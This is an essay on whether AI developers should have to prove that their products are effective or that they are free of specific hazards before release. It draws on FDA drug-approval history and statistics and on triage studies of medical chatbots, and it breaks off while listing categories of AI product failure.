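# Proof of efficacy and exclusion of hazards as burdens of proof on AI developers

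## What a developer can be asked to prove before release

A burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence for a proposition. Whoever bears it loses if the evidence falls short. In a criminal trial the prosecutor bears it, so the defendant goes free if the evidence is weak. Product law can place this burden on manufacturers. An American drug company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and since 1962 the company has had to show that the drug is effective as well as safe.

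Politicians, researchers and some AI companies have proposed similar duties for AI developers, but they disagree about what a developer should have to show. Some want evidence that a product does what its developer offers it to do, which is a burden of proving efficacy. Others want evidence that the product will not cause a specific serious harm, such as a biological attack or a missed medical emergency, which is a burden of excluding a hazard. A government could enforce either burden through what Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, call approval regulation, which requires a minimum of experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on them.

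### Four questions about a burden of proof

A call for "proof" is incomplete unless it specifies who must supply the evidence, what claim the evidence must support, what standard it must meet, and what happens when it is missing or unclear.

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the large technology companies, examined American practice in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It found that the system relied almost entirely on accountability after the fact, for harms that under-resourced regulators and investigative journalists had uncovered, so outsiders had to supply the proof. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the developers of the most advanced models should carry this burden instead, by presenting safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting).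 It also describes it as fairly likely that the burden will keep falling on the businesses that deploy the models.

The claim that a model is "safe" is not yet specific enough to test. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against drug-style approval, objects that requiring models to be "proven safe" leaves open what safety means, who defines it and how long proof would take. The objection is fair, but it applies more to vague rules than to burdens of proof themselves, because a rule can name the harm that a developer must rule out.

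Whether test results are sufficient proof depends on the standard they have to meet. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes a fairly high standard, under which regulators could require positive evidence that developers understand how their systems work and have adequate safeguards. An absence of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. Leaving the standard unstated also causes problems. In a July piece on the federal government's evaluations of advanced models, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes vetting, complained that some models had left the market and come back while "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release".

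*What happens if the evidence is unclear?* The answer to this question sets the default, and it probably settles more cases than the other three questions, because evidence about new technology is usually unclear. An unproven drug stays off the market, while an AI product goes on sale if its developer has no burden of proof. Other defaults fall in between. The *GPT-5 System Card* reports that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its GPT-5 reasoning model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI still released the model, but with the safeguards it reserves for models that can.

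### Efficacy, effectiveness, fitness for purpose and safety

Efficacy is a product's ability to produce its claimed benefit under test conditions. Effectiveness, in most medical writing, means benefit in ordinary use, though the American drug statute uses "effectiveness" to mean efficacy. With AI products, efficacy and effectiveness can differ greatly.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared how well large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) handle medical scenarios alone with how well people handle them using the models. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, and the researchers gave them to three LLMs. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned them either to consult one of the same models or to use whatever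 they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Transcripts partly explain the results. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and users often failed to take up correct suggestions. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. But a developer who had submitted only the 94.9% result would have proved the models' efficacy when working alone, not their effectiveness when people use them.

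Evidence of effectiveness is slower and more expensive to collect. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which 103 clusters of clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI aid. The main analysis covered 9,347 patient visits.

Fitness for purpose is adequate performance at a stated task, for stated users, in stated conditions. It depends on the intended use, which is the use the developer offers the product for, as its labelling and claims show. A tool that is fit for helping a nurse sort patients may be unfit for helping a frightened parent at night.

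Safety is a matter of risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A hazard is anything that could cause harm. Bleach is a hazard whether it is in a locked cupboard or on the kitchen floor, but the risk to a toddler is far smaller when it is locked away. For an AI model, the hazard might be an ability to give expert help with a virus. A developer can therefore defend the claim that a model will not cause a given harm by showing that the model lacks the ability (an inability argument), or by accepting that it has the ability and showing that safeguards keep the risk low.

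### The model and the product built on it

The most capable AI models are general-purpose. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, many of which its developer never lists. Companies build products on such models, so lawmakers have to decide whether the burden of proof applies to the model, the product or both.

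Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that most of the important definitions leave the boundary between an AI model and an AI system ambiguous. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and its architecture, while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface. Liability can depend on this distinction. In a Chinese case over an app called AlienChat, a court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material but did not fault the underlying model, because it found that components of the app had elicited the material.

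A burden of proof may be impossible to meet if it falls on the wrong company. A start-up that builds a symptom checker on someone else's model can run a trial of its own product, but it would struggle to find out whether the model could help a terrorist. The model's developer can test for that, but does not know what the start-up has promised its customers. American regulators are considering a way to combine the two companies' evidence. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that contain generative AI, asking for comments on evaluation before sale and monitoring after it. The paper suggests that a model's developer could voluntarily submit a confidential file to the agency. A lawyer in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) likens this to the maker of a gel capsule telling the FDA what is in it, so that the agency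 can assess another company's drug that uses the capsule. The device maker would still have to make the case for the device.

### Checks before sale and penalties after harm

Under premarket approval, a product may not go on sale until a regulator agrees, so the developer must make its case before anyone is hurt. The alternative is to let products go on sale and rely on fines, recalls and lawsuits when something goes wrong. In a lawsuit, the injured person normally has to show that the product caused the injury, which is hard when the product is a conversation. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) includes a video report about one such case, in which a man is suing OpenAI over what he alleges was bad medical advice.

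The AI Now Institute thinks checks before sale are potentially the strongest form of regulation, because a company that cannot sell without approval has a strong reason to comply. It says the FDA's power drops noticeably once a drug is on the market, and that fines are often just another business expense for AI companies. Critics of approval raise objections about delay and politics, but these are about whether the burden is worth imposing, not what developers would have to prove.

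### A symptom checker and the model beneath it

*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* describes more than a decade of mixed results from software that takes a person's symptoms and suggests how urgently to seek care. General-purpose models now do this too. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health to a limited group in January 2026 and opened a revised version to American users in July. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the July version ran on GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ones. Two weeks later OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with newer models but kept the product's name.

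Each burden raises a different question about the chatbot and about the model:

| | Proving efficacy | Excluding a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The symptom-checking chatbot | Does it direct people to the right level of care? | Will it leave someone with an emergency waiting at home? |
| The general-purpose model | Does it perform well, and at which of its countless uses? | Could it help a novice make a biological weapon? |

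Whether the chatbot counts as effective depends first on the purpose OpenAI offers it for. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* describes it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". On that description, OpenAI might have to prove only that the chatbot helps people understand test results and prepare for appointments. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reply in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that people will use it for triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) despite the disclaimer.

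Researchers tested ChatGPT Health on triage, using 60 written cases in 16 variations each. In cases with one correct answer, it got 93.0% of the semi-urgent ones right. It advised seeing a doctor in 64.8% of cases where the patient could have stayed at home. In 33 of 64 emergency responses (51.6%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the right answer was the emergency department. Those 64 responses came from only four cases covering two conditions, asthma and a complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, it made no such errors.

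How much this proves depends on the standard. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) put the same cases to six other models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. On the four emergency cases, the models gave insufficiently urgent advice 17% of the time when they had to answer with a letter from A to D, as in the original test. They did so 50% of the time when they answered patient-style messages in free text, but every one of those "errors" was advice to get care the same day, an option missing from the four-point scale. A rule that said only "show that emergencies are handled safely" would let a developer choose the format with the lowest error rate. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, newer models still gave insufficiently urgent answers to high-risk respiratory questions,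 ChatGPT-5.5 in 4 of 50 responses (8%) and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50. The standard has to specify whether an 8% failure rate is acceptable, because further testing can't settle that.

This product can also meet one burden and fail the other. A chatbot that told every user to go to the emergency department would never leave an emergency at home, which would exclude that hazard completely, but it would be useless for triage. Of the 480 responses in the test that had a single correct answer, 64 involved emergencies, so a chatbot that got every emergency wrong and everything else right would score 87%. It could well pass a trial whose endpoint (the outcome chosen in advance to judge success) was average accuracy.

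For the underlying model, the two questions are even less related. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports on both. On HealthBench Professional, a test of health tasks that clinicians face, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.0, against 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. This is evidence of efficacy for one family of uses, under test conditions. The same document reports four tests of the laboratory skills that a novice would need to create a known biological threat. The model exceeded OpenAI's warning level on three, so OpenAI treats it as having "High" biological capability and relies on safeguards to limit the risk, rather than arguing that the hazard is absent. A higher HealthBench score would not rule out this hazard, and a model that failed all four biology tests could still give terrible advice about asthma.

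### Two appeals to the same drug law

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that the administration was considering an order under which new AI models that might create security vulnerabilities would be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) links the remark to concern about cyberattacks on business and government networks. Hassett did not mention whether the models are useful. Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) reports that the White House soon softened its position, and rejects the comparison with drugs altogether. President Trump later signed an order that invites vetting of top models, according to 560 The Answer's *Trump signs an executive order that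 invites vetting of top AI models* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier proposed something close to Hassett's version to a Senate subcommittee, asking for a licensing agency and tests for dangerous capabilities that a model must pass before deployment.

The AI Now Institute draws a different lesson from the FDA. It argues that the FDA judges safety and efficacy in parallel, while AI policymakers have concentrated on harm and rarely asked developers to show that their products deliver the advertised benefits. Without that evidence, nobody can tell whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

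Both camps cite drug regulation, but they ask for different evidence. Hassett wants evidence about hazards such as cyberattacks, which a randomised trial showing that a symptom checker gets people to the right care would not provide. The AI Now Institute wants evidence of benefit, and passing cybersecurity tests would not show that the product had helped any patients.

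## Proof of effectiveness in American drug law since 1962

Early in the twentieth century, American officials who wanted a worthless medicine off the market had to prove the case against it. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let them seize adulterated or mislabelled drugs, but it did not require anyone to test a drug before selling it. In 1911, in a case about Dr. Johnson's Cure for Cancer, the Supreme Court held that the ban on misleading labels covered a drug's ingredients and identity, not promises of a cure. Congress then banned false promises of a cure, but only where the seller intended to defraud.

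Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* describes the case of Banbar, a diabetes "cure" containing milk sugar and horsetail. Some diabetics took it instead of insulin. The FDA seized it in the mid-1930s and charged its owner with fraud. The owner produced thank-you letters from customers, but officials matched a sample of them with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still ruled for the owner because he had not meant to cheat anyone, and Banbar stayed on sale.

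### The 1938 law and its sixty-day clock

In 1937 a company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. It checked the mixture's taste and colour but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died. The FDA had legal grounds to act only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which implied, falsely, that it contained alcohol.

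Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Before selling a new drug, a company now had to send the FDA an application with evidence that the drug was safe for the uses on its proposed label. If the FDA did not object within sixty days, which it could extend to 180, the application took effect and the company could start selling the drug.

The maker already had the burden of proving safety, since the FDA could refuse an application that failed to show the drug was safe. But a drug with weak evidence went on sale by default unless an official noticed the weakness and acted before the deadline.

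The 1938 Act did not require proof that a drug worked. Officials rejected some worthless treatments for cancer and diabetes as unsafe, reasoning that a drug with no benefit cannot justify any risk, but they did not apply this reasoning to most products. In a case the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted, the FDA told Hynson, Westcott & Dunning that its studies of Lutrexin were too poorly controlled to justify the company's claims for the drug, which it recommended for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and period pain. The FDA still let the application take effect because the law allowed it to judge only safety. A total of 9,457 applications took effect between 1938 and 1962.

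### Why a safety disaster led to an effectiveness rule

Thalidomide was a sedative that a German company introduced in 1956, and women in many countries took it for morning sickness. FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with the agency's historian John Swann, recounts what happened in the United States. An application to sell the drug reached the FDA in September 1960 and went to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer. She thought its evidence looked more like testimonials than clinical research, and returned it as incomplete before the sixty-day deadline. When reports of nerve damage appeared in early 1961, she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The applicant complained to her superiors, who backed her. Late that year, doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. It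 caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases worldwide and about 17 in the United States. About ten of the American cases came from samples that the applicant had given to more than 1,000 doctors in the name of research.

A stubborn official had used the existing safety rule to keep thalidomide off the American market. An effectiveness rule might not have kept it out, because thalidomide seemed to be a good sedative. The effectiveness rule came out of an earlier dispute over drug prices.

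In 1959 Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, opened hearings on drug prices. Companies defended their prices by pointing to the cost of research, including research on products that failed, so the senators began asking about the research. Junod reports that a former medical director of the drug company Squibb agreed that failure was the essence of research, but said the trouble was that "they market so many of their failures". Louis Lasagna, an expert in clinical pharmacology, testified that properly controlled comparisons of drugs were almost impossible to find. The FDA's chief counsel later recalled how companies had tested drugs. A company doctor would hand out samples to local physicians, and one would write back that he had tried the drug on eight patients and "they all got along fine".

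Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961, but drug companies, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, as did some members of his own party. The bill made no progress until July 1962, when he and his staff leaked the story of Kelsey and thalidomide to the *Washington Post* and the opposition collapsed. As FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* recounts, both houses of Congress passed the legislation unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later.

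Some of the 1962 law's provisions responded to thalidomide. Companies would have to submit the results of animal or other laboratory tests before trying a drug on people, and researchers would need patients' consent, with some exceptions. The effectiveness rule responded to Kefauver's witnesses, who had complained that patients were paying for drugs nobody had properly tested, but the law got the votes to pass because of thalidomide. The two concerns overlapped in that Kelsey had objected to the same kind of evidence the hearings had exposed, friendly letters from doctors.

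### The grounds for refusing a drug

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* prohibited anyone from selling a new drug unless an approval was in effect. The government had 180 days to approve an application or offer the maker a hearing, but the drug could no longer go on sale just because the government missed that deadline.

Section 505(d), as enacted, required the government (in practice the FDA) to refuse an application if any of these was true:

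1. The maker had not run adequate tests, by all reasonably applicable methods, of whether the drug was safe for its labelled use.
2. The results showed that the drug was unsafe, or "do not show that such drug is safe".
3. The manufacturing methods could not preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity.
4. The government had too little information to tell whether the drug was safe.
5. There was "a lack of substantial evidence" that the drug would have its claimed effect when used as labelled.
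6. The labelling was false or misleading.

An FDA official could refuse a drug under the first, second or fourth ground because of an unclear safety result, without any evidence that the drug had harmed anyone. Drug law therefore requires the maker both to prove efficacy and to exclude hazards. The same section of the statute contains the burden Kevin Hassett wants for AI and the one the AI Now Institute wants.

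Even after approving a drug, the FDA must withdraw the approval under section 505(e), after offering the maker a hearing, if new evidence means that the drug is no longer shown to be safe or lacks substantial evidence of its effect. If there is an imminent hazard to public health, the government can suspend the approval before the hearing.

In this law, a drug counts as safe if FDA finds that its benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions on its label. The standard allows for some harm because all drugs have adverse effects, as FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) acknowledges. Showing that a drug is safe therefore requires evidence of benefit, since even mild side effects are unacceptable if the drug does nothing. But a trial large enough to show that a drug works may still include too few patients, or follow them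 too briefly, to show that it is safe.

The test of effectiveness in section 505(d) is whether the drug will have the effect it "purports or is represented to have", so the maker's own claim determines what the maker has to prove. A company that sells a pill for headaches must show that the pill relieves headaches, but not that it prevents strokes or works better than existing pills. If the company later wants to sell the same pill to prevent strokes, it needs evidence for that claim.

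A company can reduce what it must prove by claiming less, though this also shrinks its market. The FDA had urged Hynson to do this in the 1950s by no longer recommending Lutrexin for threatened miscarriage. But the claim cannot be trivial, because the FDA also requires the effect to be clinically meaningful, which means large enough and of the right kind to matter to patients. A drug that shortened a two-week cold by ten minutes would fail even if a very large trial had measured the effect precisely.

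### What counts as substantial evidence

"Substantial evidence" is a fairly low standard in American law. Junod reports that a former FDA chief counsel placed it between a scintilla and a preponderance, which means more than a trace of evidence but less than enough to make a claim more likely true than not. Congress chose not to require a preponderance.

The requirement is strict because of how the law defines substantial evidence. The evidence must consist of "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, by qualified experts, and must allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug will have its claimed effect. This wording was a last-minute compromise. A government lawyer saw its significance, remarking that the language "gives us all kinds of power", but the industry does not seem to have realised what it was agreeing to.

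Congress left "adequate" and "well-controlled" undefined, so the FDA defined them in regulations that took their lasting form in 1970. The regulations require a study to have a written plan with a clear objective, a sound way of choosing patients and assigning them to groups, steps to limit bias, and a suitable statistical analysis. Above all, a study needs a control, a comparison that shows what would have happened without the drug.

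The control matters because patients often improve for reasons other than the drug. Many illnesses pass by themselves, people tend to feel better when they expect to, and doctors who believe in a treatment may see improvement that isn't there. If 70% of patients recover after taking a drug, the drug may be excellent or worthless, depending on how many would have recovered without it.

The FDA recognises several kinds of control. The comparison group can take a placebo (an inactive copy of the drug), a different dose, an established treatment, or nothing. Researchers can also compare their patients with past patients, which works best when a disease has a predictable course. The choice of control affects what a result means. The FDA points out that if a new drug does about as well as an established one, either both drugs worked in the trial or neither did. To rule out the second possibility,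 the maker has to rely on earlier trials in which the established drug clearly did better than a control.

Random assignment keeps the groups comparable. When doctors choose who gets a new treatment, they tend to pick their healthier patients, which makes the treatment look better than it is. The British statistician A. Bradford Hill used random assignment to avoid this bias in a trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis, published in 1948. Britain could not afford enough of the drug for everyone, which justified choosing the recipients at random. Many trials also use blinding, which means that patients, researchers or both do not know who is getting the drug.

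A well-planned trial can still give unreliable results if it is run badly. The FDA gives the example of a trial that measures how far patients can walk in six minutes, where the drug's effects reveal who is taking it. Patients who know they are on the real drug may try harder. Heavy dropout can also bias the results if the patients who leave differ from those who stay.

A clinical endpoint measures how patients feel or function, or whether they survive. A surrogate endpoint is a substitute, such as a laboratory measurement, that researchers expect to predict clinical benefit. The FDA approved the first statin in 1987 because it lowered cholesterol, without waiting for evidence that it reduced heart attacks. Surrogates can make trials shorter and smaller, but a drug could improve the measurement without helping the patient, so the maker has to justify the link. The FDA prefers clinical endpoints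 where they are feasible.

Whichever type a company uses, it should choose its main endpoint before the trial starts. If a useless drug has a 1-in-40 chance of appearing to help on any one outcome, it has about a 40% chance of appearing to help on at least one of twenty unrelated outcomes. A company that chose its endpoint afterwards could report only the outcome that looked like a success.

### Testing the drugs already on sale

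Congress also applied the new rule to most older drugs. It gave makers two years to gather evidence of effectiveness for drugs introduced under the 1938 Act. About 4,000 of these were still on sale, along with thousands of copies that other companies sold without filing their own applications.

In 1966 the FDA hired the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences to review the drugs it had approved before 1962. Thirty expert panels examined about 16,500 claims and found that 70% lacked substantial evidence. Only 434 drugs proved effective for everything their makers claimed.

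The FDA then decided which products could stay on the market. By 1984, it had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still pending. Almost a third of the products it had ruled on failed, a much lower rate than the 70% for claims, partly because a drug with one proven use could remain on sale after its maker dropped the others.

"Not effective" here means that the maker had failed to supply the required evidence, so some of the 1,051 may have worked. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, remembered most of the old studies as "inadequate beyond belief", and a bad study can fail to show that a drug works. Still, doctors had been prescribing these products for years after the FDA had checked them for safety. The review is probably the best evidence of how many unproven products can stay on the market when the law requires proof only of safety.

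Removing drugs from the market was harder than reviewing them, because the statute entitled their makers to an opportunity for a hearing. Thousands of hearings would have overwhelmed the FDA. Courts blocked its first attempts to avoid them, including one against Upjohn's combination drug Panalba. The FDA then wrote its definition of a well-controlled study into regulations and refused a hearing to any maker that could not offer any evidence of that kind. By the end of 1971, it had disposed of dozens of hearing requests without granting any.

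Hynson challenged this procedure over Lutrexin. Its first submission to the review contained a list of published articles, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The FDA asked for more, found the additional material inadequate, and withdrew approval of the drug without a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court decided the case in 1973 as *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning*.

The justices upheld the procedure. They wrote that the manufacturer carries the burden of showing substantial evidence, and that Congress had regarded doctors' impressions as "treacherous", however fervently held. Hynson had also argued that Lutrexin was not legally a "new drug" because experts generally recognised it as effective. The Court answered that such recognition must itself rest on substantial evidence, since a company could otherwise use its reputation among doctors to avoid the trials the law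 required.

The FDA still had to give Hynson a hearing, because a majority of the justices thought the company's own submission was good enough to earn one. But the general rule was now almost the reverse of the one that had saved Banbar in the 1930s, when its maker won with a stack of grateful letters even though the government had produced death certificates. After *Hynson*, a maker with nothing but letters would lose without a hearing.

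### One successful trial or two

For decades the FDA normally expected two successful trials. The statute refers to "investigations", in the plural, and an ineffective drug is much less likely to succeed by chance in two trials than in one.

Trials commonly use a one-sided error rate of 0.025, so a drug that does nothing has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in a trial. If two trials are independent, the chance that such a drug appears to work in both is 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

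A regulator needs a different number, the probability that a drug that has succeeded in a trial actually works. FDA notes that this also depends on how plausible it was before the trial that the drug would work, and on the trial's power, which is the chance that it will detect a drug that works.

Suppose companies test 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial has 80% power and a 2.5% false positive rate. After one trial each, 80 of the working drugs and about 22 of the 900 useless ones succeed (900 × 0.025 = 22.5), so a drug that has succeeded once is about 78% likely to work (80 ÷ 102.5). If a drug must succeed twice, 64 working drugs and on average fewer than one useless drug get through (900 × 0.025² ≈ 0.56), so a drug that has succeeded twice is about 99% likely to work.

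In general, if a share *p* of candidates work and a drug succeeds in all *k* of its trials, the probability that it works is:

$$\frac{p \times 0.8^k}{p \times 0.8^k + (1-p) \times 0.025^k}$$

The starting share makes a great difference when there is only one trial:

| Share of candidates that work | Likely to work after one success | Likely to work after two successes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 95% |
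| 10% | 78% | 99% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

A two-trial rule also rejects more working drugs than a one-trial rule (36 of the 100 in the example, rather than 20), and patients may wait longer for the rest.

This arithmetic holds only if the maker reports every trial. If a company ran five trials of a useless drug and could choose which to submit, it would have about a 12% chance of getting at least one success and about a 0.6% chance of getting at least two. This is why the FDA wants to see all the relevant trials, and why a well-run trial that finds no effect can cast doubt on one that succeeded.

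It also assumes that only chance can produce a false success. Two trials with the same flaw, such as a misleading endpoint, can both succeed because of it. The FDA therefore thinks two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than two identical ones.

A company could guard against a lucky result without a second trial by running one larger trial with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,600. By the usual formula for sample size, keeping 80% power would take about 2.1 times as many patients as an ordinary trial, or roughly as many as two ordinary trials together. The larger trial would protect against luck as well as those two trials would, and it would reject fewer working drugs. The main benefit of a second trial is that it can catch mistakes that a larger version of the first would repeat.

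### How one trial became the default

In 1997, Congress amended the law to let the FDA accept one adequate and well-controlled investigation plus "confirmatory evidence" if the agency decides, based on relevant science, that these are sufficient. The FDA used this option often. More than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had only one pivotal trial (the main trial supporting an approval), according to an analysis cited by BioPharma Dive. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 onwards, the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. He worries that this weakens the evidence for both safety and effectiveness.

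In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its biologics centre, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, previously the exception, would normally be enough for a new product. They accepted that under the old rule a company "must be lucky twice", but argued that modern biology offers other ways to check a result and that several badly designed trials can mislead as easily as one. A pivotal trial costs between $30 million and $150 million, and they hoped that cheaper development would lower drug prices. The FDA could still ask for a second trial, for instance if a drug's workings were poorly understood or its benefit was short-lived.

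*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) collected the first reactions. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, called the announcement "brave but precipitous" and objected that a two-page opinion piece gave no data and mentioned no consultation. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly headed the FDA's drug centre, said the change and how the agency announced it were among his reasons for leaving. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the other factors in the article reasonable and noted that some large heart trials he had worked on had essentially met the statistical standard of two trials anyway. But he wanted more detail than a journal article had room for.

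Most of this is criticism of how the agency made the decision, and Makary and Prasad had a fair point about quality. Their weaker point is that the old system also let through products that later proved unsafe or ineffective. That shows that two trials are not a guarantee, but it gives no reason to think that one would do better. The argument about luck also leaves out safety. Dropping a trial usually means that fewer patients take the drug before it goes on sale, so rare harms are harder to spot.

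Even for drug companies, the policy may have a drawback. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* uses a hypothetical 4% chance that a supply failure, such as medicine getting too warm in transit, ruins a trial's data. At that rate, a company running two independent trials has a 0.16% chance of losing the data from both, while a company running only one has a 4% chance of being left with no usable data.

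Makary and Prasad have since left their posts, and RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* points to a retreat from policies that Makary announced in journals. By then, however, the one-trial approach had a firmer basis than an article. In June 2026 the FDA issued revised draft guidance that describes two ways to win approval with a single trial:

- The maker combines an adequate trial with *strong* confirmatory evidence, generally from well-controlled trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or of similar drugs that the FDA has already approved.
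- If such evidence does not exist, the maker runs a *highly persuasive* trial, with an endpoint such as death or irreversible illness, and supports it with evidence from earlier stages of development.

In the 10% example, two successes make a drug 99% likely to work. One ordinary success would do the same only if the drug were about 76% likely to work before the trial began. Good trials of closely related drugs might raise the probability that far. Early laboratory and small-scale results are less likely to. They are often the reason for running the large trial, so the starting estimate may already include them, in which case counting them again as confirmation adds nothing. The trial itself then has to be stronger, and the draft calls for that. FDA acknowledges that the usual 0.025 error rate may not be strict enough when a drug's prospects are poor, but does not say what rate would be.

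Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists this among the points that need examples, along with what makes a trial "highly persuasive". It also suggests that, while the old default required a company to explain why one trial was enough, the FDA may now have to explain why it wants a second. The maker's formal burden of proving effectiveness would not change, but an agency short of staff or under political pressure might insist on a second trial less often.

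European regulators are more cautious. The European Medicines Agency has accepted single-trial applications since 2001, but only when the evidence is "exceptionally compelling" and the statistical result is considerably stronger than usual. In September 2026 its leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position".

The American guidance is not final. The FDA marked the June version "Not for Implementation" and stopped taking comments on 22 September, and Clinical Supply Leader still described it as a draft on 3 December. Even the final version will not bind companies or the agency. It also will not change the statute, which permits one trial but does not guarantee that one will be enough.

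### Weaker evidence and animal evidence

The FDA accepts more uncertainty about effectiveness when a disease is deadly, rare or without a good treatment. It may allow a higher error rate, a comparison with past patients, or confirmatory evidence about how the drug acts on the disease's known cause. It reasons that wrongly rejecting a drug does more harm when patients have nothing else to try. Doctors for America (2026), a physicians' group, accepts flexibility about how companies produce evidence on rare diseases, but not about "whether a drug must be shown to work". The FDA's draft makes the same distinction in principle, since every drug must still meet the substantial-evidence standard. In practice the distinction is hard to see, because a standard that tolerates enough uncertainty no longer excludes drugs that don't work.

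Researchers sometimes cannot test a drug's effectiveness on people. They can't expose volunteers to a nerve agent to see whether an antidote saves them, and real poisonings are too rare and chaotic to study. When human trials would be unethical or unfeasible, FDA regulations known as the Animal Rule let a maker establish effectiveness with studies in appropriate animals. The rule covers only products for serious or life-threatening conditions caused by toxic biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear substances. The maker still has to prove that the product works, but the proof now also assumes that what protects the animal will protect a person, which nobody can test directly until an attack or accident happens.

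## The demand that AI developers prove their products work

The AI Now Institute found that many AI products go on sale in the United States without any standardised evaluation. Their buyers are in much the same position as people who bought medicine before 1938. Some critics want AI developers to prove that their products work before selling them, as drug companies have had to do since 1962.

### A catalogue of failures

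*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that people on both sides of debates about AI tend to assume that it works. Companies assume this in their advertising, and critics often do too when they warn that a product will be too persuasive or too powerful, a habit that Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype". Audits of hiring software, for example, rarely test whether it can pick good employees. They mostly check that it doesn't select members of protected groups at less than 80% of the usual rate, so software that chose applicants at random would normally pass.

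Regulators can weigh a working product's benefits against its harms. The paper argues that a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh and should not be on the market.

But what does "works" mean? Raji and colleagues consider three definitions and find all of them incomplete:

- A product works if it is fit for its intended use. But some intended uses are impossible.
- A product works if it lives up to the seller's claims. But the seller may choose a specification that would not solve the buyer's problem.
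- A product works if it meets the expectations of everyone with a stake in it. But this is too broad, because it brings in ethical concerns that have little to do with performance.

These gaps matter less for a burden of proof than they might seem. American drug law defines effectiveness by the seller's claim, and the FDA closes the gap in that definition by also requiring an effect large enough to matter to patients. An AI rule could do something similar.

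Instead of settling on a definition, Raji and colleagues studied how products fail. They started with a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, compiled with the help of journalists. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology claimed to be AI, machine learning or data-driven, and in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. They labelled the causes, merged the labels over several rounds, and ended up with four families of failure:

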